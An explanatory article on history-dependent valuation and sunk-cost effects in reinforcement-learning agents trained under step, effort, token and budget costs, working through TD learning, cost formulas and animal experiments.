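# Predicting and testing history-dependent valuation in reinforcement-learning agents trained under step and compute costs

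## What history-dependent valuation is and why standard theory predicts none

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The agent acts in an environment, such as a maze, a video game or a computer on which it runs commands. At each step it receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, called the reward, and a new state. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training adjusts it so that the agent collects more reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single attempt at the maze. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent the policy and the other quantities the agent has to learn.

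Designers usually want an agent to reach its goal efficiently as well as reliably, and they build this into the task. The most common method is a step penalty, a fixed negative reward for every action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets up shortest-path problems this way, with a cost of 1 for every move until the agent arrives. A designer can also penalize effort (such as the force a simulated leg applies), penalize each token (the word fragment in which language models read and write), or impose a budget, a hard limit on steps, tokens or calls after which the episode ends. All of these make some routes to an outcome more costly than others. The question is whether an agent trained under such costs comes to value an outcome more because the route to it was costly.

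An agent shows history-dependent valuation when it values the same outcome, with the same future ahead, differently depending on how it reached that outcome. Spent cost is the reward, steps, effort or compute that the agent has already used up and cannot recover. It is distinct from remaining cost, which is what the agent must still use up to reach the outcome. A forward-looking agent is one whose choices depend only on future rewards, costs and constraints, so spent cost has no influence of its own.

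Experiments on animals give a reason to expect history-dependent valuation in artificial agents. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022) reviews experiments in which starlings that had worked harder for one of two food sources later preferred that source, even when neither required any work. The analogy with artificial agents has some basis, since the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a classic model of animal conditioning, is a special case of an update rule that many of these agents use, but it is incomplete. The biologists' explanation is that food was worth more to a bird in a depleted state, and the bird learned that higher value. An artificial agent's reward is a number that the environment supplies, and that number is the same whether the agent took two steps or nine to earn it.

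If a trained agent is forward-looking, anyone who knows the rewards and the remaining costs can predict how it will choose between two outcomes. If it is not, its choice also depends on the costs of each route during training, which a description of the outcomes would not include, so its preferences are not only about outcomes.

### Three behaviours that go by the name of sunk cost

Economists call a cost that has already been incurred a sunk cost. People writing about animals, humans and machines have used the term for at least three behaviours that need different tests.

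The starlings show overvaluing, which means rating an outcome more highly because it took more work to get. Kacelnik and colleagues link their result to "sunk cost" observations in humans, but they caution that the birds chose to get without work what hard work had typically brought them. This is a preference for the outcome and isn't evidence that the birds preferred the work. The matching experiment for an artificial agent is an outcome test, in which the agent chooses between two equally good outcomes that it reached at different cost in training.

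Persisting, by contrast, means carrying on with a course of action because one has already put money, effort or time into it. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes roughly this definition from Arkes and Ayton. Persisting is also called the Concorde fallacy, after the supersonic airliner that the British and French governments kept funding although they knew it would never succeed commercially. It is hard to show that anyone persists for this reason, because the more one has already invested, the less one usually still has to invest to finish. Savannah sparrows, for example, defend a nest more fiercely as hatching approaches, which could be because of the care they have already given or because a nearly hatched brood needs less further care than a new one.

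A study of mice by Maestripieri and Alleva, which the essay also describes, separates the effect of what an animal has already invested from the effect of what it stands to lose. Some mothers raised four pups from birth and some raised eight. A third group raised eight until a few hours before the test, when the experimenters took four away. A fourth group lost four of their eight pups for ten minutes and got them back. When a male intruder was introduced, mothers with eight pups at the time of the test defended them more vigorously than mothers with four. The two groups with four did not differ, though one had nursed twice as many pups for eight days. The mothers' defence therefore depended on how many pups they stood to lose, not on how much care they had already given. A persistence test for an artificial agent likewise needs to offer a choice to continue or quit, with the remaining cost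 held fixed and the cost already incurred varied.

An agent could overvalue without persisting, or persist without overvaluing. Overvaluing appears in a fresh choice, long after the agent incurred the cost, while persisting appears mid-episode, before the agent has reached anything.

The phrase is also used in reinforcement learning, with another meaning. In *The Courage to Stop*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) use "sunk cost fallacy" for agents that run every episode to its end because the standard set-up gives them no way to stop early. They trained two versions of one agent for a million steps each in mazes with long unproductive branches. One version had an extra rule, LEAST, that ends an episode early when the agent's own estimate of future return falls below a threshold drawn from recent episodes. When estimates are positive, the rule lowers this threshold if the agent still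 seems to have something to learn there. As the mazes grew longer, the ordinary version's score fell to about 60 out of 100, while the score of the version with LEAST stayed nearly level.

That is good evidence that forced completion wastes practice, but not evidence of history-dependent valuation, since an agent without a stopping action will continue to the end of a dead branch however low its value estimate. LEAST derives its stopping signal from estimates of future return, so the agent already had the information it needed to quit and lacked only a way to do so.

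### Why past costs drop out

The quantity that the agent tries to maximise is the return. From step t onward it is

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum starts at the present step, and Murphy also calls it the reward-to-go. The value function V gives the expected return from a state, and its companion Q gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state. Under the best possible policy, V satisfies the Bellman equation:

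V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

The value of state s is the immediate reward R plus the discounted expected value of the next state s′, maximized over actions a. Every term on the right-hand side of the equation refers to the present or the future.

The same result follows from splitting an episode at step t. The return from the first step equals the discounted rewards received before step t plus γ^t G(t). Nothing the agent does from step t onward can change those earlier rewards, so they add the same constant to every option and don't affect which option is best.

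Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 1 for each step, with no discounting. A state three steps from the goal is worth 10 − 3 = 7, however many steps the agent took to get there. An agent that took two steps will finish with a total of 5 and one that took nine will finish with −2, but both have 7 to gain by continuing. If quitting gives a reward of 5, both should continue; if it gives 8, both should quit. If quitting gives no reward, the agent that took nine steps should still continue, because it would finish with −9 if it stopped. Continuing is not a sunk-cost error here, even though the episode's total will be negative.

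The same arithmetic gives the null prediction for overvaluing. Suppose two goals each give a reward of 10, one at the end of a two-step corridor and the other at the end of a nine-step corridor. At the corridor entrances the goals are worth 8 and 1, so a well-trained agent will take the short corridor because less cost remains. One step from either goal, the value is 9, so the longer corridor should not add to its goal's value. A single agent may still always pick the same goal, because a policy that takes the higher estimate will act on a difference of one thousandth. The prediction is therefore about many agents trained from different random starts, which as a group should not favour the goal that cost more to reach.

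An agent does not know these values in advance and has to estimate them. The plainest way is the Monte Carlo method, which plays an episode to the end, adds up the rewards that followed each state, and moves the estimate for that state towards the sum. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, does not wait for the end. After each step it applies

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. The target r + γ V(s′) contains the agent's own estimate for the next state. Updating one estimate towards another in this way, and not towards the full observed return, is bootstrapping.

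The update rule passes information about reward backward from the goal. Suppose all estimates start at zero, η is 1, and an agent repeatedly takes the last three steps to the goal. The estimate for the state three steps out is −1 after the first episode, −2 after the second, and 7 from the third onward, once the reward is included. The calculation uses nothing that happened before the agent entered that state.

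Many current agents combine an actor, the policy that chooses actions, with a critic that estimates value, often by TD learning. After an action, the training algorithm subtracts the critic's estimate, called the baseline, from the return that followed. Actions that did better than the baseline become more likely. Murphy lists five common quantities for weighting the actor's update, from the plain sum of rewards to the one-step TD error, and all five count rewards only from the action onward.

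### Where the argument can fail

The result rests on three conditions, and training can violate any of them.

The state has to be Markov, meaning that it describes the present fully enough to make the past irrelevant for predicting the future. What the agent observes often falls short of that. Murphy gives the example of a camera image of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each calling for a different action. This problem, in which different situations look identical to the agent, is called state aliasing. Budgets create the same problem less visibly. With a limit of 12 steps and a goal three steps away, an agent that has used nine steps can just reach the goal and one that has used ten cannot, so the same position has two different values. If the state includes the number of steps left, the two cases are different states and the Bellman argument holds. Otherwise, the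 agent can only learn some average of the two values.

A hidden remaining cost has a similar effect. McAfee and colleagues, quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, point out that when a project's total cost is unknown, the amount already spent is evidence about how much is left. In their model, past spending is irrelevant to a rational decision only if the chance of finishing with the next unit of money never changes. An agent that uses past spending as evidence is still forward-looking, though its behavior may resemble that of an agent that is not.

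Rewards also have to add up step by step. Murphy notes that most of the literature assumes a reward that depends on the current state and action, or on the latest transition, and that real goals often do not fit. In the MineDojo project, which trained agents in Minecraft on goals such as shearing a sheep, a learned model had to score a run of recent video frames because a single moment could not show whether the agent had succeeded. Costs can be non-additive too. Suppose the designer in the earlier example charges 0.1 times the square of the total number of steps. The last three steps then cost 2.1 for an agent that has taken two steps and 6.3 for one that has taken nine, so the state is worth 7.9 to the first and 3.7 to the second. Past costs rightly affect the state's value here, and they lower it.

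The last condition is that the estimates have converged on the true values. Convergence proofs exist for small problems, where the agent keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, but they assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and that the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. Actual training stops long before that, and the agent gets less training on outcomes at the end of high-cost routes because it reaches them less often. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting estimate of zero, the estimate for a reward of 10 is about 6.5 after ten visits and above 9.9 after fifty. An undertrained agent would thus tend to undervalue the outcomes of high-cost routes, the opposite of what the starlings did.

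Neural networks weaken the guarantee further because all states share one set of weights, so correcting one state's value changes the values of others. Murphy reproduces a classic counterexample by Baird with seven states and a reward of zero everywhere. The true value of every state is zero and the approximator can represent that exactly, yet TD learning on data from a different policy drives its weights to infinity. Most training runs are far more stable. But because the weights are shared, penalties incurred before an outcome can change the estimated value of the outcome itself, and the Bellman equation does not determine whether they raise or lower it.

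## Working out how far spent costs should matter under each kind of cost

Whether spent cost should influence a choice depends on how the designer imposes that cost. Before calling an agent's behaviour biased, an experimenter therefore has to compute what a forward-looking agent would do under the same costs. A forward-looking agent continues when the best expected return from continuing exceeds q, the return from quitting.

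### Step penalties

With a step penalty of c, a reward of R on arrival, n steps to go and no discounting, the agent should continue if

R − c·n > q

As in the earlier example, the steps already taken do not matter. With a discount factor γ the rule becomes

γ^(n−1)·R − c·(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) > q

With R = 10, c = 1, γ = 0.9 and three steps to go, continuing is worth about 5.4, compared with 7 without discounting. With discounting, the agent should therefore accept a reward of 6 for quitting.

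Because discounting also favours early rewards, some designers use it in place of a step penalty. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, argue that it is much less sensitive to tuning. But changing the discount factor γ can change the optimal behaviour, so designers who change it have to work out that behaviour again. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, computed the best routes through a grid where a stretch of cliff separates the start from the goal and wind sometimes pushes the agent towards the edge. Lowering γ made the best route longer, because the distant goal then counted for less against the nearby penalty for falling.

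The reward on arrival also matters. In one of their tasks, Zhou and colleagues used a reward of −1 per step and 0 at the goal. An agent that cannot quit will take the shortest route. If the designer added a quitting action with a reward of 0, the best policy would be to quit at once, since every route to the goal has a negative return. A persistence test therefore needs an arrival reward greater than q + c·n.

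Some designers charge for steps only when the agent succeeds. In the grid tasks of Lin and colleagues, failure pays 0 and success pays 1 − 0.99·N/N_max, where N is the total number of steps and N_max is the limit. An agent that has already taken s steps should continue if

1 − 0.99·(s + n)/N_max > q

Here the steps already taken do affect the value of continuing. Suppose the limit is 100 steps, the goal is ten steps away and quitting gives a reward of 0.5. An agent that has taken 20 steps should continue, because success will give about 0.70, but one that has taken 60 should quit, because success will give only about 0.31. Quitting avoids the penalty for the earlier steps, whereas an ordinary step penalty has already been applied whatever the agent does next. If quitting gives no reward, both agents should continue, although the goal is still worth less to the one that has taken more steps.

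### Effort costs

In simulated robotics the charge usually depends on how hard the agent pushes. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, describe the standard reward for two simulated runners as forward velocity plus an "alive bonus" minus a control cost. With the usual quadratic control cost, the reward per step is

r = v + b − k·‖a‖²

where v is the velocity, b is the bonus for not having fallen over, a is the list of forces that the agent applies, and k is the price of effort. The agent should continue if the best plan for the rest of the episode, net of its effort, is worth more than q.

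The agent now chooses how much each step costs, so it must decide how hard to work as well as whether to continue. Suppose a goal is a distance D away, and each step at speed x costs c for time and k·x² for effort. Reaching the goal takes D/x steps and costs cD/x + kDx in total. This total is lowest at x = √(c/k), where it equals 2D√(ck). With c = 1 and k = 0.25, the best speed is 2, and reaching a goal six units away costs 6. An agent that has moved at speed 1 for ten steps should still move at speed 2 from now on, rather than stay at speed 1 or go faster than 2 to make up for lost time.

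Past effort matters if it changes what the agent can do next. A robot that has drained its battery may have too little charge for the fast route, so its remaining charge is part of its present state. Similarly, earlier work had depleted the starlings, so they were in a different condition when they received the food.

The alive bonus causes a different problem for studies of persistence. Wang and colleagues warn that per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes or delayed termination. Suppose the bonus is 1 per step, the effort cost is 0.4 per step, and 50 steps remain before a time limit. Staying upright is then worth 30, so an agent should ignore a goal that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. This behaviour depends entirely on future reward, though it might look like stubbornness.

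### Prices on tokens and tool calls

Language models incur costs in tokens and in tool calls, which are requests to outside programs such as a search engine. Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems with the reward

reward = 1[correct] − λ·length

where 1[correct] is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, length is the number of tokens in the response, and λ is the price per token. Suppose the model would be right with probability p if it answered now, and with probability p′ if it wrote n more tokens first. It should keep writing if

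p′ − p > λ·n

At a penalty of 0.001 per token, writing another 200 tokens is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points, whether the model has already written 300 tokens or 3,000. Earlier tokens still matter if they contain most of the solution, because a nearly finished solution raises p′. A persistence test on a language model therefore has to hold both probabilities fixed while varying the number of tokens already written. This is difficult because the model uses those tokens to work out its answer.

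Charging only for correct answers changes the rule. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), the reward is

reward = 1[correct]·(1 − α·f(length))

with α below 1. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) writes out f as a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, applied to (length − mean)/std. The mean and standard deviation come from the lengths of the model's correct responses to the same question. The rule for writing n more tokens after L tokens is now

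p′·(1 − α·f(L + n)) > p·(1 − α·f(L))

and L does not cancel. Suppose α = 0.5, the mean is 1,000 tokens, the standard deviation is 200, and the model has a 60% chance of being right if it stops. After 1,000 tokens, it should write 200 more only if they would raise that chance above about 71%. After 1,600 tokens, about 62% is enough. The curve flattens for long responses, so a model that is already far over the average pays very little for going further.

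Here an agent should persist more because it has spent more. An experimenter who measured only how often the model continued would report a sunk-cost effect, even though the model was responding correctly to its reward. The effect occurs because the curve flattens. A penalty on correct answers that rose linearly would have the opposite effect, as it did in the grid example.

If an agent is penalized for spending only when it succeeds, the expected penalty for continuing also depends on its chance of success. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains a search agent with a tool reward for correct answers, proportional to the budget saved, so a model with almost no chance of answering correctly gives up almost no expected reward from this term by making another call. The method also gives the tool reward less weight on questions the model often gets wrong, which further reduces the penalty for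 extra calls on those questions. Long, fruitless searching on hard questions is therefore weak evidence of a sunk-cost effect in an agent trained this way.

Past calls should also matter when an agent is penalized only for tool calls above a limit. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) bases this limit on the number of calls in a reference solution, so a task with a four-call solution allows six calls before any penalty. On that task, an agent can make a fourth call without penalty but not a seventh. Past calls should make the agent less willing to continue because they determine the penalty for the next one. The agent can only estimate that penalty, since it does not see the reference solution.

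### Hard budgets

Some budgets cancel the reward when the agent overspends, instead of ending the episode. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for an agent that pays to use tools:

reward = J·1[total cost ≤ B]

where J is a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the answer, B is the budget, and the second factor is 1 if the agent stayed within the budget and 0 if it did not. The optimal rule is to choose the option with the highest expected reward among those that the remaining budget can still pay for.

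Suppose an agent is three steps from outcome A, which gives a reward of 10, and six steps from outcome B, which gives 14. Collecting either reward ends the episode, steps carry no penalty, and the budget is 10 steps. If the agent got there after three steps, it has seven left and should go for B. If it got there after six, it has four left, can't reach B, and should take A. With a budget of 13, an agent that has used six steps has seven left and should go for B. The best choice differs between the last two cases, even though the agent has used six steps in both, because it depends on how many steps are left.

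Under a fixed budget, an agent that has spent more steps has fewer left, which would make it switch from B to A even if its past had not changed its preferences. An experimenter can separate the two effects by varying the budget and the spent steps together so that the number of remaining steps stays constant. A forward-looking agent should then make the same choice throughout.

The switch point also depends on how reliable the agent's actions are. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of leaving the agent where it was, and the agent must commit to one outcome at the start. With seven steps left, it reaches B in time with probability 0.85, so B is worth about 11.9 against 10.0 for A. With six steps left, it reaches B only if every step works, which has probability 0.53. B is then worth 7.4, so the agent should take A. Someone who calculated the switch point assuming perfect movement would mistake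 that choice for excessive caution.

An agent can face both a step penalty and a budget. With a penalty of 1, B is worth 14 − 6 = 8 and A is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so the agent should still prefer B when the budget lets it reach B. Above a penalty of 4/3, it should prefer A however large the budget is.

To follow the optimal rule, the agent needs to know what it has left. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) makes the remaining budget a variable in the state and subtracts the cost of each action from it:

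b(t+1) = b(t) − cost of the action at t

with separate counts for tool calls and output tokens. Many standard environments instead hide the time limit from the agent.

Softer budgets can produce persistence of their own. Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, trained a controller, a language model that chooses the reasoning strategy for another model at each step and observes the fraction of the token budget remaining. Penalizing only overspending, they point out, would have encouraged the controller to stop early on questions it had not solved. They therefore used

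reward = 1 + α·min(b, 0) if the answer is correct

reward = −α·|b| if it is wrong

where b is the fraction of the budget left at the end, negative if the controller overspent. A wrong answer with budget left over now costs something. Suppose α = 0.5, 60% of the budget remains, and the chance of a correct answer is stuck at 20%. Stopping now has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8·0.5·0.6 = −0.04. Using up the rest of the budget to no purpose has an expected reward of 0.2, so a forward-looking controller should keep going on a question that it has no prospect of getting any better at. (In practice a 10% margin around the budget carries no penalty, which changes these figures slightly.) The incentive to use up tokens comes from the budget that remains, and it shrinks as the controller spends more. A sunk-cost effect would grow.

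A limit on average cost works differently from a limit on each episode. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the standard formulation, called a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximizes expected reward subject to

expected total cost ≤ d

When the limit applies to the average cost over episodes, the agent may exceed it in one episode and stay under it in another. Under mild conditions, some optimal policy for this problem depends only on the current state, and not on the cost already incurred in the episode, because the limit acts like a fixed penalty on each unit of cost. Steps already taken therefore matter under a ten-step cap on each episode, because they determine how many remain, but not under a ten-step cap on the average.

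### Penalties that make quitting the best choice

Rearranging the step-penalty rule shows when an agent should give up:

c > (R − q)/n

Suppose a goal pays 10 and quitting pays nothing. An agent should quit if the penalty per step is above 5 when the goal is two steps away, or above about 1.1 when it is nine steps away. At a penalty of 1.2, it should walk down a two-step corridor but refuse a nine-step one. This complicates an outcome test, which requires the agent to complete both routes during training.

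Penalty size has a large effect on trained agents too. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe area. They added a fixed penalty for unsafe states to the reward and tried coefficients of 1, 5 and 50. With a coefficient of 1, the robot maximized its reward but incurred very large safety costs, while with 5 it minimized the costs but never learned to earn any reward. Their method, which enforces a limit on the average cost, adjusted the trade-off automatically and kept the cost close to the limit.

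The robot had no quitting action, but a policy that avoids costs and earns nothing is equivalent. The robot may have settled on avoiding costs before it learned to run well, so the result does not prove that doing nothing was optimal at a coefficient of 5. An untrained agent has the same problem under a step penalty. If it reaches a goal worth 10 only one time in five and takes 20 steps per attempt, with a penalty of 1 per step, an attempt returns 2 − 20 = −18 on average. Quitting is better at that stage of training, even if a skilled agent would reach the goal in three steps and earn 7.

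Token penalties can cause the same collapse. Su and Cardie found that, with a fixed penalty, accuracy and response length both fell sharply after about 100 training steps. They then raised the penalty when accuracy was above a reference level of 0.62 and lowered it when accuracy was below. The penalty started at 0.001 per token and reached zero by about step 100, and the model cut its responses by more than half while losing less than 0.04 in accuracy. Keeping the starting penalty would have been unsafe because responses averaged about 5,000 tokens before training, for a total penalty of 5, while a correct answer earned 1. Any response longer than 1,000 tokens had a negative reward even if it was right, so an immediate wrong answer scored better. The model did collapse when the penalty adjusted too slowly.

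Applying the token penalty only to correct answers avoids this problem, because a correct answer then always earns more than a wrong one, however long it is. But it makes spent tokens matter, as the earlier calculation showed. A designer who wants spent tokens not to matter needs an additive penalty, set low enough that finishing remains worthwhile.

### Objectives that count the past

In all the schemes so far, the agent maximizes an average return, but some agents have other objectives. For instance, a foraging animal that maximizes food per hour should stay longer in a patch after a longer journey. Two kinds of objective in reinforcement learning depend on the past more directly.

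One applies a risk measure to the total return of the episode. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, consider objectives of the form

maximize E[ f(c + G) ]

where G is the future return, c is the "stock", which is a running total of past rewards plus a starting value that the designer chooses, and f is a function applied to the sum. (With discounting, the stock is rescaled at each step.) If f leaves the sum unchanged, the stock drops out, as past rewards do in the standard case. For most other functions it stays in.

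Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 5 or a coin flip between 12 and 0. If it maximizes its average return, it should flip the coin, which is worth 6 on average, whatever it has spent. If it instead maximizes the probability of finishing the episode above zero, its choice should depend on what it has spent. After spending 2, it should take the sure reward, which guarantees that it finishes at +3. After spending 11, it should flip the coin, because the sure reward would leave it at −6 while the coin gives it an even chance of finishing at +1.

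Conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst outcomes up to some percentage, leads to a similar reversal. With a suitable starting stock, maximizing it amounts to minimizing the expected shortfall below a target. If the target is zero, an agent that has spent 2 should take the sure reward, which leaves no shortfall, because the coin leaves an average shortfall of 1. After spending 11, it should choose the coin, since the average shortfall is 5.5 with the coin and 6 with the sure reward. Continuing is often the risky option in a persistence test, so an agent with either objective could correctly become more persistent as its losses grew.

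Exponential functions are the exception. If f(x) = −e^(−βx), past and future returns separate into a product, so the past multiplies the value of every option by the same positive number and cannot change their order. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a proof that, without the stock in the state, methods that work backward from the end of an episode can optimize only exponential functions, at least for episodes of limited length without discounting. With the stock in the state, they can optimize many more. The team also built a deep reinforcement-learning agent that takes the stock as an input. A single trained version could obtain a range of specified scores in the video game Pong when the experimenters set its stock accordingly, so a neural network can learn to use accumulated reward given as an input.

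The other kind of objective is a target return. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a policy on recorded episodes to predict the next action from past states and actions and the return the agent should go on to obtain. It has no value function. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) writes the return still demanded as

demanded return = target return − rewards received so far

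Subtracting a reward of −1 raises the target return by 1. If the target starts at 7 and the agent wastes three steps at −1 each, the target rises to 10. The policy receives this higher number as input even though nothing in the agent's surroundings has improved.

In the choice between A and B, now with a penalty of 1 per step and no budget, A returns 7 and B returns 8 from the agent's position. Given a target of 7, a policy that has learned from recorded runs to both should head for A. If it bumps into a wall once and stays where it was, the step penalty raises its remaining target to 8, and it should head for B. A forward-looking agent would choose B both times. After three bumps the remaining target is 10, which is more than either A or B returns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that too high a target can take the policy outside the range of its training data, and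 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that training does not constrain its behaviour there.

It is uncertain how closely a trained policy follows the formula's predictions, because *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* reports that the original method's actual return often doesn't match the target. The survey also describes an experiment by Emmons and colleagues in which a small network without the transformer architecture did about as well on most simulated locomotion tasks. The dependence on past rewards thus comes from the target return, and a test for history-dependent valuation should treat any policy that takes a target return as a separate case.

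The table gives the forward-looking prediction for each scheme, or the correct one where the objective itself counts the past.

| Cost scheme | What the agent must observe | Should spent cost affect choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on every step | Its position and the steps to go | No |
| Effort cost per action | Its physical state, including any charge left | Only through what it can still do |
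| Additive price per token or call | Its progress and the price | No, once the chance of success is held fixed |
| Charge only on success | The amount spent so far | Yes; the direction depends on the formula |
| Free allowance, then a penalty | Calls made and the size of the allowance | Yes, through the price of the next call |
| Hard budget per episode | The budget left | Only through what remains |
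| Limit on average cost | Its position | No |
| Risk measure on the whole-episode return | Accumulated reward | Yes, except with exponential functions |
| Target return | The return still demanded | Yes, by design |

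## Tracing the learning rule: when bootstrapping and baselines carry past costs into value

Training may not produce the choices a forward-looking agent should make. An agent learns its preferences through many small updates, and the update rule could let the costs of a route affect the value the agent learns for the outcome at its end. If the agent observes everything that matters, such as its position and the number of steps it has left, missing information cannot cause history-dependent valuation, so any that appears must come from the learning process.

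### Where one-step updates settle

In the one-step TD update, the learning rate scales a correction called the TD error:

TD error = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

An estimate stops drifting once its TD error averages zero, which gives the fixed point of the rule:

V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

In the earlier example of a two-step and a nine-step corridor, the last cell of either corridor leads to the end of the episode, which has a value of 0, so the cell's estimate settles at 10 − 1 = 9. Each equation contains only a reward and the value of the next cell, so the eight penalties that the agent received on its way to the last cell of the long corridor do not affect that cell's estimate. They lower the estimates for the cells where the agent received them and for cells further back.

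La Camera and Richmond (2008), in *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules*, prove the same result for a wider family of rules, on tasks where a fixed series of steps ends in a reward. These rules set the target for each state to a weighted sum of the estimates for later states, with weights that depend only on how many steps remain. The estimate for the final state equals the reward, however long the route was. The estimate one step earlier is a multiple of that, so it doesn't depend on route length either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier state.

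The family includes TD(λ), which blends predictions made one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. Programs often implement TD(λ) with an eligibility trace, a fading record of the states that the agent has recently visited. The algorithm uses the trace to update the estimates for those earlier states with the latest TD error, not to carry past rewards or costs into later estimates.

### Before the estimates settle

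An undertrained agent tends to undervalue the outcomes of costly routes only if its initial estimates are too low. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an initial estimate of 20 for a reward of 10, the estimate falls to about 13.5 after ten visits and 10.05 after fifty, so the agent values the less-visited outcome more.

Designers sometimes set high starting estimates on purpose to encourage exploration, but they can also do so by accident. In tasks that give −1 per step and 0 at the goal, the last cell is worth −1, so a starting estimate of zero is too high. After ten visits the estimate is about −0.65 and after fifty it is about −0.99, so the goal at the end of the costlier route again looks better than it is.

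Agents that learn Q from the best next action have another source of error. Their target uses the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The higher estimate then averages 0.5. If the errors are only 0.2, it averages 0.1. Estimates for rarely visited states tend to be noisier, so this error would favour places at the end of costly routes if the agent still has choices to make there, but not outcomes that end the episode.

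All of these errors shrink with further visits. An effect that they cause should fade as training continues.

### What shared features can do

Errors caused by a limited set of features can persist however long the agent trains. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Understanding Procrastination* (Feng, Nagase and Morita, 2021) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. A simulated student moves through five states, from the start of an assignment to its completion. Moving to the next state costs 0.1, staying put costs nothing, and finishing gives a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.85. The student estimates a state's value by multiplying its discounted closeness to the goal (1 at the goal, 0.85 one step before, 0.72 two steps before) by a single learned weight w, rather than keeping a separate estimate for each state.

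The student had to move forward every time for 20 episodes, and could then choose whether to do so for another 20. From the start of the second 20, it stayed put more than once per state on average, and it procrastinated more as the episodes went on. Moving forward was mostly the better choice according to the true values. Feng and colleagues explain that moving forward also reduces the remaining cost, and that an estimate based on closeness to the reward does not properly account for this.

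The same model shows where past costs end up. During the compulsory episodes every step forward produces a TD error of exactly −0.1, whatever the weight is, because the discounting built into the feature cancels the discounting in the target. At the goal the error is 1 − w. The weight settles where these errors, each multiplied by the state's feature, add up to zero:

w = 1 − 0.1 × (0.85 + 0.72 + 0.61 + 0.52) ≈ 0.73

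The goal is worth 1, but the student values it at 0.73 because the costs of the route have entered its estimate of the goal's value. If a two-step route and a nine-step route had separate weights, the same calculation would give goal values of about 0.84 and 0.56, so the student would value the goal with the higher route costs less.

A different feature reverses the sign. Suppose an agent can see everything in the two corridors, but its approximator can only represent value as a linear function of the steps already taken. Value rises along each corridor as the remaining cost falls, so the line slopes upward. A least-squares fit to the true values, with every cell counted once, has a slope of about 0.5 per step. It puts the last cell of the long corridor at about 8.0 and the last cell of the short one at about 4.4, although both are worth 9. In a persistence test, this agent would value continuing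 about half a point more for every step it had already taken. The poor fit would cause this, since the learning rule uses only future rewards and costs.

A deep network is far more flexible than either of these approximators, and the size and direction of its value errors depend on what its features happen to track.

### A rule that carries value forward

La Camera and Richmond tried to explain behaviour that standard TD learning cannot produce. They pooled earlier data from 24 rhesus monkeys that had to complete a series of one, two or three identical trials (four in some cases) to get a drop of liquid. In each trial, the monkey held a bar and had to release it shortly after a red dot turned green. A visual cue showed how far along the series the monkey was. After an error, the monkey repeated the same trial instead of restarting the series.

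The monkeys made more errors when the reward was further off. They knew how to do the task, because errors fell to about the level of rewarded trials when the experimenters picked the cues at random. The trial just before the rewarded one is equally far from the reward in a series of two and in a series of three, yet 20 of the 24 monkeys made fewer errors on it in the longer series. The difference was statistically significant in 12 of those 20. La Camera and Richmond call this the schedule length effect. It did not depend on the look of the cues, since it also appeared with patterns that were not ordered by brightness.

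Their explanation adds one term to the TD error, a fraction σ of the value of the previous trial. At the fixed point,

V = r + γ V(next) + σ V(previous)

The first trial of a series has no previous trial, so its last term is zero. Suppose the reward is 1, and let V₁, V₂ and V₃ be the values for the successive trials.

A series of one trial has V₁ = 1.

A series of two has V₁ = γV₂ and V₂ = 1 + σV₁. Substituting the first into the second gives

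V₂ = 1 / (1 − γσ)

A series of three has V₁ = γV₂, V₂ = γV₃ + σV₁ and V₃ = 1 + σV₂, which gives

V₃ = (1 − γσ) / (1 − 2γσ)

For one monkey, the best fit was γ = 0.4 and σ = 0.3, so γσ = 0.12. The last cue before the reward is worth 1, 1.14 and 1.16 in series of one, two and three trials, although the reward is the same each time. The next-to-last cue is worth 0.45 in a series of two and 0.53 in a series of three, whereas standard TD learning would give 0.4 for both. The last cue's value never exceeds about 1.162 however long the series is, so with these parameters, comparing series of three and twenty trials would show almost no difference. The effect was stronger for another monkey, with γ = 0.3 and σ = 0.8, where the last cue was worth 1, 1.32 and 1.46.

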